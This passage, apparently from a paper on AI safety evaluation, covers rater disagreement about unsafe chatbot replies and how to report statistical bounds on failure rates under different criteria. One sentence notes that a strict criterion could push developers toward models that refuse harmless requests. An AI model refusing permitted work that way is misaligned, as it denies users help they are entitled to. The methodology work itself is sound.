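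The experts and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the experts considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the majority did. The share considered unsafe is therefore 26 percentage points higher with the experts' labels than with the majority's. The conversations were deliberately provocative, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The experts may notice harms that others overlook, but they also helped write the rating guidelines, and ordinary users may not share their standards.

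Ratings can also vary with raters' backgrounds. In one conversation from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the reply unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Most datasets have only three to five raters per conversation. At these rates, a majority of three randomly chosen White raters would call the reply unsafe about 30% of the time, compared with about 78% for three Black raters.

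Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate their point, and both groups are small, so the typical difference may be much smaller. Their wider analysis covers 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, and uses a statistical model to separate the effects of the rater from those of the conversation. They found that ethnicity, gender and age affected ratings in combination, and that the severity of the content also mattered. Some groups were very small, and one had only ten raters, all Indigenous.

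Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell sincere disagreement from carelessness or a badly designed task. Oesterling and colleagues tried to separate these causes by fitting a simple set of rules to each rater's labels and comparing it with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters misunderstood the task, which was to judge the chatbot's reply, and flagged conversations because the user had said something harmful. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe, but the policy was not clear about this.

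The rules also differed between groups. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot changed the subject in a friendly way. Millennial raters considered the chatbot's reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age caused the difference. The 123 raters they describe include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed, so some of the apparent differences may be noise.

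### Choosing what to guarantee

The simplest option is to adopt one written criterion before testing and state it next to the bound. This gives a single quantity to estimate, and the usual corrections for labelling error apply. The bound is useful to readers who accept the criterion, but readers who prefer a broader one learn little about the failures they care about. The other options cover more than one view of failure, but they give looser bounds or require more labelling.

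Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 outputs at random, and labellers apply two criteria to each without error. They find that 8 outputs comply with a prohibited request and 5 could plausibly cause harm. Two outputs meet both criteria, so 11 meet at least one. In a separate test, the evaluator has ten raters judge each output, with new raters drawn for each one from a defined population, such as adult users in one country. At least one rater objects in the case of 20 outputs, and three or more object in the case of 7.

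| Quantity | Outputs counted | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that comply with a prohibited request | 8 | 1.57% |
| Outputs that could plausibly cause harm | 5 | 1.16% |
| Outputs that fail on either criterion | 11 | 1.81% |
| Outputs that at least half of raters would object to | 7 | 1.39% |
| Outputs that at least a fifth of raters would object to | 20 | 3.24% |

The bounds for compliance and harm each have a 2.5% chance of error, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. Readers can therefore choose either criterion after seeing the results. An evaluator who had chosen compliance alone in advance could have reported a bound of 1.44%, so covering both criteria loosens the bound only slightly here. Ten criteria would loosen it more, because the evaluator would have to divide the 5% chance of error among ten bounds.

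The third row is the strictest reading, which counts an output as a failure if it fails any of the criteria. It needs only one bound, which also covers each criterion separately because every output that fails one criterion is already counted. Oesterling and colleagues similarly propose adding the rules distinctive of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that the combined policy flags whatever any group considers harmful. But the strictest reading may count as failures many outputs that most people find acceptable, and a developer might be able to meet a low limit only by making the model refuse harmless requests.

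If the strictest reading is applied to labellers instead of criteria, so that an output counts as a failure when any labeller flags it, the labellers' mistakes also add up. In Wan and colleagues' test of eight labellers, 122 of the 1,040 responses (11.7%) were flagged by at least one, more than twice the human figure of 4.6%. Many of the flagged responses were refusals. Counting every output that any individual rater objects to is even less practical. If each rater carelessly flags a random 1% of harmless outputs, a panel of ten will flag nearly 10% of them, and a panel of 100 will flag 63%.

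In the last two rows, an output counts as a failure if at least a minimum share of raters would object to it. Guerdan and colleagues use thresholds of this kind and leave the choice of threshold to whoever will use the results. The calculation has to allow for small panels, which can miss some of these failures. If exactly a fifth of the population would object to an output, the chance that none of ten random raters objects is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Flagging every output that receives an objection therefore catches at least 89% of those that a fifth or more would object to. The upper bound on the share of outputs with an objection is 2.89%. Dividing it by 1 − 0.8^10, as in the U/t bound, gives an upper bound of 3.24% on the share that a fifth or more would object to.

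For the threshold of one half, the evaluator counts only outputs with three or more objections. An output that half the population would object to has about a 94.5% chance of receiving that many, so the bound is 1.31%/0.945, or 1.39%. In both cases, the minimum sensitivity, t, follows from the random choice of raters, so the evaluator doesn't need a calibration set to estimate it. But 1,000 outputs require 10,000 ratings. If the same ten people rated every output, the calculation would not hold, because all ten might share an unusual view.

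A bound on the share of objectionable outputs also depends on who rates them. If an output fails when more than half of raters object to it, the reply about the lynching tree would pass among the White raters and fail among the Black raters. An evaluator could set a separate limit for each group and count an output as a failure if it exceeds any group's limit, but would then need a panel from every group for each output.

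To show that a model does fail, the evaluator should count only the outputs that fail on every criterion. Two of the 1,000 outputs do, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.04% on the failure rate. The bound is weak, but it holds whether readers care about compliance or harm.
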